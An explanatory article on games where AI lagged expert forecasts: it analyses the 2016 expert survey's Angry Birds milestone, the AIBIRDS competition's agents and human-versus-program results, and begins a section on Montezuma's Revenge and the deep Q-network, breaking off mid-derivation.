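# Games where AI progress lagged predictions: Angry Birds, Montezuma's Revenge and NetHack

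## Game milestones and the 2016 expert forecasts

Researchers have long used games to measure progress in artificial intelligence (AI), because games have fixed rules, scores and human players to compare programs with. In some games, most notably Go, programs overtook the best human players years before most experts expected. Progress took longer in others, including Angry Birds, a phone game in which the player slings birds at towers of blocks; Montezuma's Revenge, a 1980s Atari game about finding a way through a trap-filled pyramid; and NetHack, a dungeon game from the same decade that draws its world in text characters. Slow progress here means slower than people expected. Those expectations are unusually well documented for games because in 2016 a few hundred machine-learning researchers predicted when AI would reach a list of milestones that included several games.

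### How a program plays a game

In a very small example game, the player starts in the middle of a corridor five squares long and can step left or right. A key lies on the leftmost square, and a locked door is on the rightmost. The player scores one point for reaching the door with the key, and nothing else scores. The shortest win takes six moves, two left and then four right.

The oldest way to build a player is to write its strategy by hand. A symbolic bot is built this way, from explicit rules and search procedures. In the corridor, it steps left without the key and right with it, so it plays perfectly at the first attempt, with no practice. But a symbolic bot is only as good as its programmers' understanding of the game, which is a serious limit in a game with hundreds of monsters and objects, though not in a corridor.

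A program can instead search if it has a simulator, a copy or model of the game in which it can try actions before taking them in the real one. There are 2⁶ = 64 possible sequences of six moves, and exactly one wins. The program can try them all and then play the winning one, without being told what a key is for. With two players, the search has to alternate between the program's best move and the opponent's best reply. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026), an account by a teacher of reinforcement learning at Cornell, describes how far search can go. Computers have solved tic-tac-toe and checkers outright. Chess is too large for that, so Deep Blue, the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had to add rules of thumb. Go is far larger still, since about 150 moves with about 250 choices at each give a tree of roughly 10³⁶⁰ positions.

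Reinforcement learning means training a program by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Its vocabulary fits the corridor easily. The *state* is whatever matters about the present situation, here the player's square and whether the player holds the key. An *action* is a step left or right, and the *reward* is the point for opening the door. The *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. At the start of training it may be no better than a coin flip everywhere. One of the simplest ways to improve it is a method called REINFORCE, which adjusts the policy after each game:

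$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; R \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, π is the probability the policy gave to the action *a* taken in state *s* at step *t*, and *R* is the reward for the whole game. After a win, *R* is 1, and every move of that game becomes a little more probable in the state where the player made it. A neural agent is a player whose policy is a neural network trained on the game in question.

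The formula also shows that the method learns nothing when *R* is zero, because the change is then zero. A coin-flipping player who gets six moves per game will win the five-square corridor about once in 64 games and can start learning almost at once. In a fifteen-square corridor, the shortest win takes 21 moves. A coin-flipping player who gets exactly 21 moves will win about once in two million games, and can't learn anything until the first win. A reward is sparse if a beginner acting at random almost never gets it. A hard-exploration game is one whose rewards lie at the end of long action sequences that random play rarely produces. The difficulty depends on the method, though. The written rule handles the long corridor as easily as the short one. So does a search that keeps track of where it has been, since fifteen squares with or without a key make only thirty states.

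AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, combined search with learning. According to Dean, the engineers first trained a policy to imitate about 30 million moves by strong human players. On its own, that policy won 11% of its games against Pachi, an open-source Go program that did not use deep networks. They then had it play more than a million games against earlier versions of itself, updating it with the REINFORCE algorithm, after which it won 85% of its games against Pachi. They used another 30 million self-play games to train a value function, a second network that estimates the chance of winning from a given board. During a match, AlphaGo searched a small part of the game tree, using the imitation policy to select moves to consider and the value function to score the resulting boards.

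Two features of Go made this possible. The rules are known exactly, so the program had a perfect simulator and could play as many practice games as its engineers could pay for. Every game also ends in a win for one side, so playing against a copy of itself always produces some reward, however badly both copies play. The fifteen-square corridor can also be simulated perfectly, but it doesn't guarantee any reward to a program that plays badly.

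In 2016, Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master* and CNRS News' *Human vs Machine* both reported that forecasters before AlphaGo had usually expected a program to need about ten more years to beat a professional at Go. According to Google DeepMind, AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

### What it means for a game to lag

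People mean different things when they say AI was slow at a game, and its progress was slow in different ways on Angry Birds, Montezuma's Revenge and NetHack.

Experts forecast a date by which programs would beat the best human players at Angry Birds, but when that date came, people were still winning. This is the clearest kind of lag because a forecast with a date and a criterion can be shown to be wrong, though such forecasts are rarer than one might think.

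Expectations for Montezuma's Revenge came from results on other Atari games. By 2015, DeepMind had a single neural agent design, the deep Q-network, that beat professional game testers on nearly half of the Atari games its engineers tried, so it was natural to expect the same approach to work on the rest. Standard deep reinforcement learning still scored almost nothing on Montezuma's Revenge for years. This is weaker evidence of a failed prediction, because people usually reconstruct such expectations afterwards. Someone who had considered how rarely the game awards points might well have predicted the difficulty.

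In a 2021 NetHack competition, symbolic bots beat the newer neural agents, when many people assumed that learning would win. A language-model agent, a general language model that plays by reading the state of the game and issuing actions or code, first won the game in September 2026. The 2021 competition compared two methods at the same time and did not test a forecast, so the newer method could lose even if the field as a whole was ahead of schedule.

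Of the three games, only Angry Birds can be direct evidence against the experts' forecasts, and the strength of that evidence depends on exactly what they were asked.

### The 2016 survey

Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran the survey with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans. They collected responses from 3 May to 28 June 2016, starting about two months after Lee Sedol's defeat. They tried to reach everyone who had published at the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences, two of the main venues for machine-learning research. Of the 1,634 researchers they contacted, 352 (21%) responded (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*).

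Because the response rate was low, enthusiasts may have been more likely to answer than sceptics. To reduce this risk, the team left the survey's subject out of the invitation, and afterwards compared respondents with a random sample of people who had ignored it. The respondents were somewhat more junior, with an average of 8.6 years in the field against 11.1, and had fewer citations. Grace and colleagues call these differences small. They also acknowledge that the researchers they surveyed represent machine learning, not AI as a whole. This probably matters more for the game forecasts than seniority does. For example, the Angry Birds competition was part of a different conference, the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), and the survey's design did not ensure that people who got the Angry Birds question had ever looked at the competition.

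The questionnaire was meant to take about twelve minutes and covered jobs, human-level AI and safety research as well as games. Thirty-two of its questions concerned narrow tasks, from folding laundry to proving theorems, and each respondent received four of them at random. If all 352 people had answered four, the tasks would have averaged 44 answers each. The actual counts ranged from 24, for the video game StarCraft II, to 52. Each forecast therefore summarizes a few dozen quick guesses by people who had not chosen the topic.

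The survey asked respondents when each task would be *feasible*, meaning that a lab with as much money and talent as any in the field could build a program for it in under a year if it chose to. The definition explicitly disregarded whether any lab would choose to. This makes the forecasts harder to check. Levermore (2023), who scored them for AI Impacts, points out that a task that has been done must have been feasible, but one that has not been done may have been feasible too. The absence of a public success therefore suggests, but does not prove, that a task was not feasible, and this evidence is weaker the less the large labs cared about the game. A working program also might not appear until a year after a task becomes feasible, so Levermore allows an extra year before marking a forecast wrong.

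Each respondent saw the task questions in one of two framings. Under the *fixed-probabilities* framing, respondents gave the number of years until the task would have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. Under the *fixed-years* framing, they gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. (The paper's appendix has 25 as the middle figure, but AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* and the published results have 20.)

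The two framings produced different forecasts, though in principle they should not have. Someone with a settled view of a task has in mind a probability that rises from 0% towards 100% over the years, and an answer under either framing is a point on that curve. The fixed-probabilities group gave 28 of the 32 tasks at least an even chance of being achieved within ten years, while the fixed-years group gave 16 tasks those odds. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023 and report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that fixed years produced later forecasts both times. The effect was not universal, however. Levermore examined ten of the 2016 forecasts and found that the fixed-years answer was later for five, the same for three and earlier for two.

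Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance in the research on which framing gives better forecasts, so they averaged over both. Grace (2017) concluded that the guesses were not very reliable but were better than nothing. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander reads the mismatch as a sign that many respondents had no worked-out view and produced a number on the spot. That seems likely, since each respondent was asked about a random four of 32 tasks in a twelve-minute questionnaire.

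### The Angry Birds forecast

The Angry Birds item read: "Play new levels of Angry Birds better than the best human players." According to a note, players try to destroy two-dimensional block towers efficiently with a catapult, and the task was the goal of the IJCAI competition. A program could not meet this milestone by memorising solutions to known levels or by beating only average players.

Thirty-nine people answered. Three sets of numbers came out of their answers, and later writers have quoted all of them:

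- In the paper's aggregate, the chance reaches 50% after 3 years, in mid-2019.
- Under fixed probabilities, the median answers were 2 years for a 10% chance, 4 years for 50% and 6 years for 90%, which means mid-2018, mid-2020 and mid-2022.
- Under fixed years, the median answers were a 90% chance within 10 years, 95% within 20 and about 99.5% within 50. The 90% date is then mid-2026.

The gap between 2022 and 2026 comes from how the question was framed. Two small groups answered different versions, and if the split was roughly even, each set of medians rests on about twenty answers. The fixed-years group could not name a date earlier than 2026, the first year on their form. Their median probability for that year was 90%, and a respondent who expected the milestone by 2020 could only show this by giving a probability close to 100%.

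The gap between 3 years and 4 has a different source, which is arithmetic. The figure of 4 years is a plain median: line up the fixed-probabilities group's answers for an even chance and take the middle one. These plain medians come from AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the fuller write-up of the results. For the paper, Grace and colleagues did something more elaborate. They took each respondent's three answers and fitted a smooth curve to them, the cumulative form of a gamma distribution, which starts at zero and climbs towards one. They then averaged the curves of all *n* respondents, from both framings,

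$$F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t),$$

and reported the time *t* at which the average curve *F* crosses 50%.

Adding the group with the later 90% date produced an *earlier* 50% date, which may be an effect of the curve fitting. The simplest gamma distribution is the exponential, and an exponential curve that passes through 90% at ten years passes through 50% at 10 × ln 2 / ln 10, or about 3.0 years. A person who wrote "90% within ten years" may thus have contributed an implied 50% date of about 2019 without being asked about any year before 2026. This is only an illustration, since the real fits used all three points and differed from person to person. Still, it is a reason to be wary of the 3-year figure, which depends on the shape of the fitted curve at dates where half the respondents gave no information.

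The even-chance dates are of little use for judging whether the forecast failed, because something with a 50% chance of happening by 2020 will quite often not have happened by then. The 90% dates are a better test. The strict one is mid-2022 and the lenient one is mid-2026, and the year's allowance in the definition of "feasible" would extend them to mid-2023 and mid-2027.

Grace described Angry Birds as the task that respondents rated easiest of the 32. That is true of the aggregate forecasts and the fixed-years answers, but in the fixed-probabilities answers, respondents expected poker slightly sooner at every probability level. When Alexander later reviewed the list, Angry Birds was the only task whose 90% date had passed without AI achieving it.

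### The other games on the list

Besides Angry Birds, six of the 32 tasks required a program to play a game well. The table lists all seven in order of aggregate forecast. The number of answers and the aggregate forecasts come from Grace and colleagues, and the medians under each framing come from AI Impacts. All forecasts are in years from mid-2016.

| Task | Answers | Aggregate: years to 50% | Fixed probabilities: years to 10 / 50 / 90% | Fixed years: chance within 10 / 20 / 50 years |
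|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry Birds: beat the best players on new levels | 39 | 3 | 2 / 4 / 6 | 90 / 95 / 99.5% |
| Poker: play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 37 | 3.6 | 1 / 3 / 5.5 | 70 / 90 / 99% |
| StarCraft II: beat the best players at least half the time, from video of the screen | 24 | 6 | 2 / 5 / 10 | 70 / 90 / 99% |
| Atari in 20 minutes: beat novices on half the games after 20 minutes of training play | 33 | 6.6 | 2 / 5 / 10 | 40 / 75 / 95% |
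| All Atari games: beat professional game testers on every one | 38 | 8.8 | 5 / 10 / 15 | 50 / 60 / 92.5% |
| Random computer game: match a novice after less than 10 minutes of play | 44 | 12.4 | 5 / 10 / 15 | 25 / 50 / 80% |
| Go with human-sized training: beat the best players after only as many games as they have played | 42 | 17.6 | 3.5 / 8.5 / 19.5 | 10 / 25 / 60% |

The size of the framing effect varies widely between milestones. For all Atari games, both groups gave a 50% chance of success within ten years. For Atari in 20 minutes, one group put the chance within ten years at 90% and the other at 40%. For Go, one group gave a 50% chance within eight and a half years, while the other gave only a 10% chance within ten. The groups largely agreed on Angry Birds, with both considering success at least 90% likely within ten years. The fixed-probabilities answers for Angry Birds also span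 only four years between the 10% and 90% dates, compared with sixteen for Go. A narrower range indicates a more confident forecast, which makes a miss a more serious error.

The order of the rows suggests what respondents found hard. The items that limit a program's experience are mostly lower in the table. The Go item is the clearest example. A program had just beaten Lee Sedol, so respondents only had to forecast when one could do so with as little practice as a human gets. According to the survey's note, AlphaGo had played perhaps a hundred million games against itself, and Lee perhaps 50,000 in his lifetime. Both Atari items also forbid knowledge specific to the game. The Angry Birds item has neither restriction, so a program could train for any length of time, or skip training and follow rules written by experts on the game. Machine-learning researchers in the spring of 2016 must have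 thought that a simple-looking phone game with no limit on practice would be solved once someone made the effort.

The all-Atari item covers Montezuma's Revenge but does not name it. Its note instead mentions Frostbite, which requires planning towards sub-goals and had been difficult for deep Q-networks. A note on the neighbouring 20-minute item adds that the original deep Q-network beat professional testers on 47% of games after hundreds of hours of play. Respondents who saw the all-Atari item were therefore told that some games were difficult. They gave an even chance of success within ten years, which left time for games like Montezuma's Revenge.

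NetHack was not among the 32 tasks. The closest was playing a random computer game, "including difficult ones", as well as a novice with ten minutes' practice. That game could in principle be NetHack, but a novice at NetHack dies early, so the survey contains no forecast of when a program would win it.

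## Angry Birds, 2012 to 2017

A level of Angry Birds has a slingshot on the left and, to its right, structures of wood, ice and stone blocks with green pigs in and around them. The player gets a fixed number of birds to launch and solves the level by destroying every pig. A pig dies once it has taken enough damage from birds or falling blocks. Red birds have no special ability. The other four kinds have one that the player triggers by tapping the screen during flight: yellow birds speed up, blue birds split into three, black birds explode and white birds drop a projectile. Solving a level earns points for the damage done and another 10,000 for each unused bird.

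For each shot, the player therefore chooses only where to release the bird and when to tap. Jochen Renz, a computer scientist at the Australian National University, points out in *AIBIRDS* (Renz, 2015) that even very young children can play successfully, which makes the task sound easy compared with chess. He started a competition to test how well programs could play.

### The competition

The first AIBIRDS competition took place in Sydney in 2012. Its stated goal was a program that plays new levels at least as well as the best human players, and the 2016 survey took its Angry Birds milestone from that goal. Teams had five weeks to write a program for the first contest, according to The Leader, an Australian newspaper. Dengji Zhao, who had never played the game before, then scored 565,000 points, 35,000 more than the best program. Renz told the newspaper that this was "probably the last chance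 for humans to win."

*The 2017 AIBIRDS Competition* (Stephenson, Renz and colleagues, 2018) describes the rules as they stood in 2017. The game runs on a server, and each program runs on a separate computer without internet access. The program receives screenshots of 840 by 480 pixels and sends back shots. It gets no other information about the objects in a level, so it has the same view as a human player. A round lasts 30 minutes and consists of eight levels that no team has seen before. Teams know in advance which kinds of bird and block can appear, so only the arrangement is new. Programs may play the levels in any order and replay them as often as time allows, but the clock keeps running while they calculate. A program's score is the sum of its best results on the levels it solves. The weakest programs drop out after each round until two remain for the final, and teams cannot change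 their programs between rounds.

Unlike Go, Angry Birds does not have exactly known rules. The result of a shot depends on the mass, friction and density of the blocks, which a screenshot does not show. The organisers could not hand out a copy of the game's physics because the developer, Rovio, had not published the source code. Renz told The Leader that even a change of "ten thousandths of a degree" in a shot can give a completely different result. The teams therefore had to build an approximate simulator or do without one.

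### One shot by the naive agent

The organisers give every team a working program to start from, the naive agent. Sakurai, a Brazilian lecturer, has published a walk-through of its code. Its procedure for one shot is short:

1. It requests a screenshot from the server.
2. A vision module finds the slingshot, birds, pigs and blocks in the image and lists the type, size, material and position of each.
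3. The program picks one of the pigs at random.
4. A trajectory module calculates two release points that would send the bird to that pig, one for a flat shot and one for a high arc.
5. The program picks one of the two at random.
6. It sets the tap for a fixed point in the flight, which depends on the kind of bird.
7. It fires, waits for the blocks to settle and takes a new screenshot.

Step 4 produces two answers because of the ordinary physics of thrown objects. If a bird leaves the slingshot at speed *v* and angle θ, it passes through a point at horizontal distance *x* and height *y* when

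$$y = x\tan\theta - \frac{g x^2}{2v^2}\left(1+\tan^2\theta\right),$$

where *g* is the strength of gravity. This is a quadratic equation in tan θ, so a target within range normally has two solutions:

$$\tan\theta = \frac{v^2 \pm \sqrt{v^4 - g\left(g x^2 + 2 v^2 y\right)}}{g x}.$$

The minus sign gives the flat shot and the plus sign gives the high one. In practice the module's result is approximate because the picture's scale varies between levels, and the module corrects its aim after each shot.

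The naive agent ignores the blocks, so it treats a pig behind a stone wall exactly like a pig in the open. If the bird hits the wall, the agent may well try the same shot again. The Register's *Aussie AI boffins let fly with Angry Birds automation code* (2013) describes an hour-long wait for the supplied program to solve the seventh level of the game's first episode.

Even so, the naive agent was hard to beat. *Creating a New Angry Birds Competition Track* (Verma, Ge and Renz, 2016) reports that the agent won the first competition in 2012 and still scored decently in later ones, and attributes this to being able to replay levels. A program that solves a level on one attempt in five has about a two-in-three chance of solving it at least once in five attempts, even if it understands nothing about the level. In 2015 the organisers added a track in which two programs take alternate shots at a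 level and get only one chance at it. Two versions of the naive agent entered and both scored zero, while a program called IHSEV won with 127,610 points. Only four programs took part, but the result fits the replay explanation. A respectable score in the main competition is therefore weak evidence that a program can predict what its shots will do.

### Three ways to choose a better shot

Most teams kept the supplied vision and trajectory modules but replaced the random choice of target. Stephenson and colleagues sort the ten 2017 entrants into three families by how each chose its targets.

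**Heuristic agents** are symbolic bots that follow rules written by people. Datalab, from the Czech Technical University in Prague, won the competition in 2014 and 2015. It chooses between four strategies based on the scene, the possible trajectories and the birds it has left. It can shoot along a trajectory that passes through as many pigs as possible, or target a group of connected blocks that protects pigs, using the blocks' position, shape and material to work out where a hit should do the most damage. It can also aim at boxes of TNT, or at round blocks or their supports.

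Eagle's Wing, a Canadian entrant built on Datalab's code, has five strategies and estimates how useful each would be with the current bird. Stephenson and colleagues write that it makes this estimate with xgboost, a machine-learning method, trained on a small set of practice levels. The project's own page, *AI-AngryBird-Eagle-Wings*, instead describes a formula tuned by hand, which would mean that the 2017 winner used no machine learning. The developers report there that they put major effort into xgboost and deep reinforcement learning, but that neither worked nearly as well as the simple model.

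If a level's solution is not on the designers' list of strategies, a heuristic agent has no way to find it.

**Simulation agents** try shots in their own physics model before firing one in the game. Polceanu and Buche (2014), in *Towards A Theory-Of-Mind-Inspired Generic Decision-Making Framework*, describe an early version of IHSEV, an agent from an engineering school in Brest. It rebuilds the scene from the screenshot in a two-dimensional physics engine. The vision module of the time drew an upright rectangle around every object, so a leaning plank looked like a large box. Polceanu and Buche therefore traced the pixels of each object and fitted the smallest tilted rectangle around them. They also froze each block in place until something hit it, because a slightly inaccurate copy of a tower can fall down by itself.

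The program then simulates 106 shots at angles 0.01 radians (about 0.6 degrees) apart. A simulation normally takes about 15 seconds, so the simulations run at three times normal speed.

Polceanu and Buche found that firing the shot that killed the most pigs in the simulation did not give the best results. With so many simulated shots, a few will look excellent only because the model is slightly wrong, and picking the maximum tends to select those. If each of the 106 shots had an independent 2% chance of wrongly looking excellent, the chance of at least one doing so would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁶, or about 88%. Polceanu and Buche therefore judged each shot together with others at almost the same angle. For example, a shot that kills three pigs while its two neighbours kill none averages one pig, so it loses to a shot that kills two pigs and whose neighbours also kill two each.

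IHSEV and the naive agent each played the first nine levels of the game four times. IHSEV's average score was about 11% higher, and it failed only four times, compared with 22 for the naive agent. The naive agent did worst on the seventh level, which had also held up The Register's reporter.

Angry-HEX, by a team from Italy, Austria, Turkey and Germany, combines rules with simulation. *The DLVHEX System for Knowledge Representation* (2016) describes a logic program that proposes targets and uses a physics simulator to predict which blocks will fall when others break, because this is hard to work out with rules alone. Angry-HEX then takes the shot with the most estimated damage to pigs, and uses damage to other objects to break ties.

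Simulation agents can find solutions that weren't programmed into them, but they are only as good as their model of the game. Felix Andrews, who entered a simulator in 2012, told The Leader that it "didn't match the world of Angry Birds". Five years later, Stephenson and colleagues still saw wildly inaccurate simulations produce "very strange and foolish shots".

They also consider simulation too slow for a timed contest, though the evidence for this is thin. Stephenson and Renz (2017), in *Creating a Hyper-Agent for Solving Angry Birds Levels*, timed the eight programs from the 2016 competition. Datalab took about 20 seconds per shot and IHSEV took 32, or roughly 91 and 56 shots in a 30-minute round. Faster programs tended to score higher, with a correlation of −0.46 between score and time per shot. But with only eight programs, that correlation could easily be due to chance, and the naive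 agent, which simulates nothing, also took 32 seconds per shot.

Reinforcement-learning agents first appeared in 2017. AngryBNU, a neural agent from Beijing Normal University, takes as input the type of bird, the distance to each possible target and a patch of 128 by 128 pixels around it, and outputs an angle and a tap time. Its training method, deep deterministic policy gradients, uses two networks. The critic learns to estimate how much reward a given shot will bring, while the actor proposes shots and is adjusted during training to raise the critic's estimate. This method suits Angry Birds because an angle can take any value in a range, so the program cannot compare all possible actions.

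Vale Fina 007, from the Technical University of Crete, uses Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of the total future reward for each action in each situation and corrects the estimate after every shot. Its designers described each object by features such as angle, area, the weight it supports and distance from the nearest pig, rather than giving the agent raw pixels.

Angry Birds offers little practice for programs that learn by playing. Stephenson and Renz found only 99 levels of the original game that the vision module could handle properly. The game also runs in real time, so at 30 seconds per shot, one copy yields about 2,900 shots a day, whereas AlphaGo had trained on millions of games. By 2017, programs could generate new Angry Birds levels, but these were for a clone of the game.

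### The 2017 results

The table gives the scores that Stephenson and colleagues report. The last column comes from a separate test on the first 42 levels of the original game, which teams could practise on before the competition. Programs had two hours for each half of that set.

| Program | Family | Qualification | Quarter-final | Semi-final | Final | 42 known levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
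| Eagle's Wing | heuristic | 416,650 | 175,510 | 350,900 | 355,700 | 1,838,470 |
| IHSEV | simulation | 415,370 | 261,600 | 415,890 | 275,110 | 1,429,280 |
| Angry-HEX | simulation | 405,340 | 242,980 | 238,040 | – | 1,534,160 |
| PlanA+ | heuristic | 455,110 | 172,410 | 225,780 | – | 1,576,200 |
| s-birds | heuristic | 155,980 | 147,120 | – | – | 955,790 |
| Vale Fina 007 | reinforcement learning | 332,630 | 106,930 | – | – | 953,930 |
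| Datalab | heuristic | 483,750 | 97,100 | – | – | 2,007,850 |
| Condor | heuristic | 282,000 | 94,600 | – | – | 956,730 |
| BamBirds | heuristic | 307,890 | 89,830 | – | – | 1,016,880 |
| AngryBNU | reinforcement learning | 0 | 0 | – | – | 1,382,540 |
| Naive agent | random pig | – | – | – | – | 1,439,660 |

Eagle's Wing won, but the finishing order is weak evidence of which program was best. Datalab had the highest score on the known levels and in the qualification round but was eliminated in the quarter-finals. IHSEV led in the quarter-finals and semi-finals and lost the final. Stephenson and colleagues acknowledge that a different program might have won if the levels of the last two rounds had been swapped. On the known levels, the naive agent outscored six of the ten entrants, including IHSEV.

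The quarter-final is the most informative round for comparing the families. Nearly every program scored lower in it than in qualification. Five of the six heuristic agents lost between 58% and 80% of their score, with Datalab losing the most, while the two simulation agents lost about 40%. The sixth heuristic agent, s-birds, lost only 6%, but its qualification score was already low. The larger losses among the other heuristic agents would be expected if the levels were unusual and those agents had no strategy for them, though the evidence comes from a single round of eight levels.

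AngryBNU had the most extreme result. It scored 763,720 on the first 21 known levels and zero in the competition. Stephenson and colleagues attributed this to overfitting, meaning that the program had learned the details of its training levels instead of skills that carry over to new ones. That is probably a large part of the explanation, but it may not be all of it. The naive agent, which shoots at random pigs and learns nothing, solved 37 of 80 levels from earlier competitions in Stephenson and Renz's test, whereas AngryBNU failed on two whole rounds. The organisers mention that some teams' own vision software occasionally missed birds or pigs altogether, though they do not name AngryBNU among those teams. Even on the 21 known levels, AngryBNU scored less than the naive agent, which got 855,370.

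The reinforcement learning agent Vale Fina 007 scored 332,630 in the qualification round, beating three of the heuristic agents. Its hand-chosen features may have helped, because a feature such as "a heavy block rests on this one" means the same thing in any level, whereas a patch of pixels rarely repeats exactly. This is only a guess, since there were just two entrants and little has been published about Vale Fina 007.

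Stephenson and Renz got a better picture of what programs could do at the time by running the eight programs from 2016 on a larger set of 80 levels from three years of competitions, under competition rules. Datalab solved 59, IHSEV and Eagle's Wing 52 each, and Angry-HEX 38, one more than the naive agent. No program was best on every level. Stephenson and Renz then built a "hyper-agent", which measures 24 features of a level, such as the number of pigs and the area of stone, predicts how each of the eight programs would score, and uses the most promising one. If that program fails, it tries the next. The hyper-agent solved 69 levels and scored about 16% more than Datalab, although its lead over Datalab was not statistically significant. The programs had partly different weaknesses, so combining them covered some of the gaps, but the hyper-agent still could not do what none of them could do.

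### A level that needed a plan

In one quarter-final level, stone blocks protect a pig, and wooden blocks hold up the stones. A bird shot directly at the pig hits stone. The solution is to hit the wood with the first bird, so that the stones fall and expose the pig, and then to hit the pig with the second bird. Stephenson and colleagues write that people can easily see this, but none of the ten programs solved the level.

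The difficulty is easiest to see in symbols. Let *r*(*s*, *a*) be the number of pigs that shot *a* destroys in scene *s*, and let *s*′ be the scene that the shot leaves behind. A program that looks one shot ahead chooses the *a* with the highest *r*(*s*, *a*). In this level, every first shot scores zero, so the right one does not stand out. A program that looks two shots ahead would instead maximise

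$$r(s,a) + \max_{a'} r(s',a').$$

Shooting the wood then scores 0 + 1, because it makes the second shot possible, and shooting the stones scores 0 + 0.

Each family missed this for a different reason. Eagle's Wing can aim at blocks that hold a structure up, but it picks the strategy that looks most useful for the current bird, and here the benefit comes only with the next one. IHSEV looks for the shot that kills the most pigs and ignores how many birds remain. Angry-HEX breaks ties by counting destroyed objects, which does not necessarily favour the wood. Q-learning can in principle learn to value a shot for what it makes possible later, but only if this happens often enough in its training levels.

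Looking two shots ahead would also have been slow. If one batch of 106 simulated shots takes five seconds, simulating a second batch after each of those shots takes nearly nine minutes of the 30 allowed for the whole round. The second batch would also start from a predicted pile of rubble, and predictions were already unreliable for a single shot. Stephenson and Renz (2018), in *Deceptive angry birds*, describe the same flaw in most programs, which look for a good next shot and do not plan a sequence. To push teams towards planning, they suggest levels in which a tempting first shot leads to a worse outcome.

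### People against programs

After each competition, the best programs play against people, mostly attendees of the host conference. In 2013, half of the human participants beat the best program, and in 2014 a third did. In both 2015 and 2016, the winning program ranked among the top eighth of human participants.

At the time of the survey, results were available only through 2015. The share of people who outscored the best program had fallen from a half to a third to about an eighth in two years, so it was reasonable to expect a program to come first within a few more years. But there was already reason for caution, because the people were conference attendees rather than the world's best Angry Birds players, and outscoring seven-eighths of a group is much easier than outscoring its best member.

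In 2017, 45 people and the four semi-finalist programs each had ten minutes to play four new levels. Forty-four of the people beat every program. PlanA+ did best among the programs, solving three levels for 73,540 points. IHSEV also solved three, for 71,020 points. Eagle's Wing solved two for 43,830, and Angry-HEX solved one for 22,920. The best person, Sebastian Rudolph of the International Center for Computational Logic in Dresden, scored 178,290. PlanA+ would have scored only about 98,000 even if it had solved the fourth level with its average score for the other three.

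The organisers had deliberately made the levels for the 2017 challenge harder, in order "to up the stakes", and attribute the programs' drop to levels that call for creative reasoning. Both the levels and the people changed between 2013 and 2017, so the figures for those years are not directly comparable. However, levels that are harder for everyone should not change the ranking much. Almost all the people overtook all the programs in 2017, so the new levels must have been harder for programs in particular. The earlier figures therefore show real progress on levels of a traditional design, but that progress did not extend to the 2017 levels, which needed unusual ideas.

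The survey's milestone did not specify what kind of new levels it meant, so forecasters who had traditional levels in mind were predicting an easier task than the one programs faced in 2017. The organisers choose the levels, which gives them some influence over how long the milestone remains unmet. They recommended that future competitions include levels designed to be hard for programs but easy for people.

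In their report on the 2017 competition, Stephenson and colleagues responded to the survey's aggregate forecast that a program would outperform people within three years. They wrote that they would be thrilled to see this happen, but that the forecast was "a severe underestimation of the challenges and complexities involved". They had watched the programs more closely than most of the survey's respondents could have, and Renz's own prediction in 2012 had already turned out too optimistic.

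## Montezuma's Revenge, 2013 to 2018

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player guides an explorer who collects keys and treasure across three different levels of 24 rooms each. A player can make about a hundred correct moves before scoring a point, whereas a program that plays Angry Birds finds out within seconds whether a shot killed a pig. The leading learning method of 2015 could not reliably get out of the first room of Montezuma's Revenge.

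### The first room

The player starts near the top of the first room, and a key hangs on the left. According to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the player reaches the key by climbing down a ladder, jumping onto a pole, jumping from there to a raised platform, climbing down a second ladder, walking left, jumping over a moving skull and climbing a third ladder. The player earns no points until reaching the key, and must then go back with it to open one of two doors. Touching the skull or falling too far costs a life.

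Aytar, Pfaff and colleagues (2018), in *Playing hard exploration games by watching YouTube*, say that reaching the key takes about 100 decisions. They note that people immediately recognize that a skull means danger and a key opens a door, so they know where to go before making a move. An untrained network lacks this knowledge, and the game awards no points for getting halfway.

### The deep Q-network

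*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced DeepMind's deep Q-network and tested it on seven Atari games. It beat an expert human player on three of them. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) tested an improved version on 49 games, using the same design and settings for every game but training a new network for each.

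The network's input is the last four frames of the game, in grey and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. Its output is one number for each available action, of which Atari games have between 4 and 18. As in Vale Fina 007's Q-learning, this number, *Q*(*s*, *a*), estimates the total future reward for action *a* in state *s*. Training moves the estimate towards the target

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

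where *r* is the reward for the step, *s*′ is the next state, and γ = 0.99 makes later rewards count slightly less. Value therefore spreads backwards. Once the network gives a high value to standing next to a key, the step that leads there gains value too, then the step before that.

The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with probability ε it picks one at random. ε falls from 1 to 0.1 early in training and then stays at 0.1. The agent also stores its last million steps and trains on random samples of them, because consecutive frames are too similar to train on efficiently.

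This worked very well on Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) reports that random play averages 1.7 points per game, so the network has rewards to learn from straight away. After training, it averaged 401 points, against 32 for a professional games tester. It also learned to dig a tunnel through the side of the wall to send the ball behind the bricks, where it destroys many of them.

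On Montezuma's Revenge, a human tester scored 4,367 after about two hours of practice. The deep Q-network scored 0, the same as random play, after training for about 38 days of continuous play. Mnih and colleagues wrote that games needing longer-term planning, such as Montezuma's Revenge, remained a major challenge for every existing agent.

### Why the key is hard to find

A simplified model shows how quickly the difficulty grows. Suppose that reaching the key depends on *k* particular choices, that exactly one of 18 actions is right each time, and that nothing else matters. Random play then succeeds with probability

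$$p = 18^{-k}.$$

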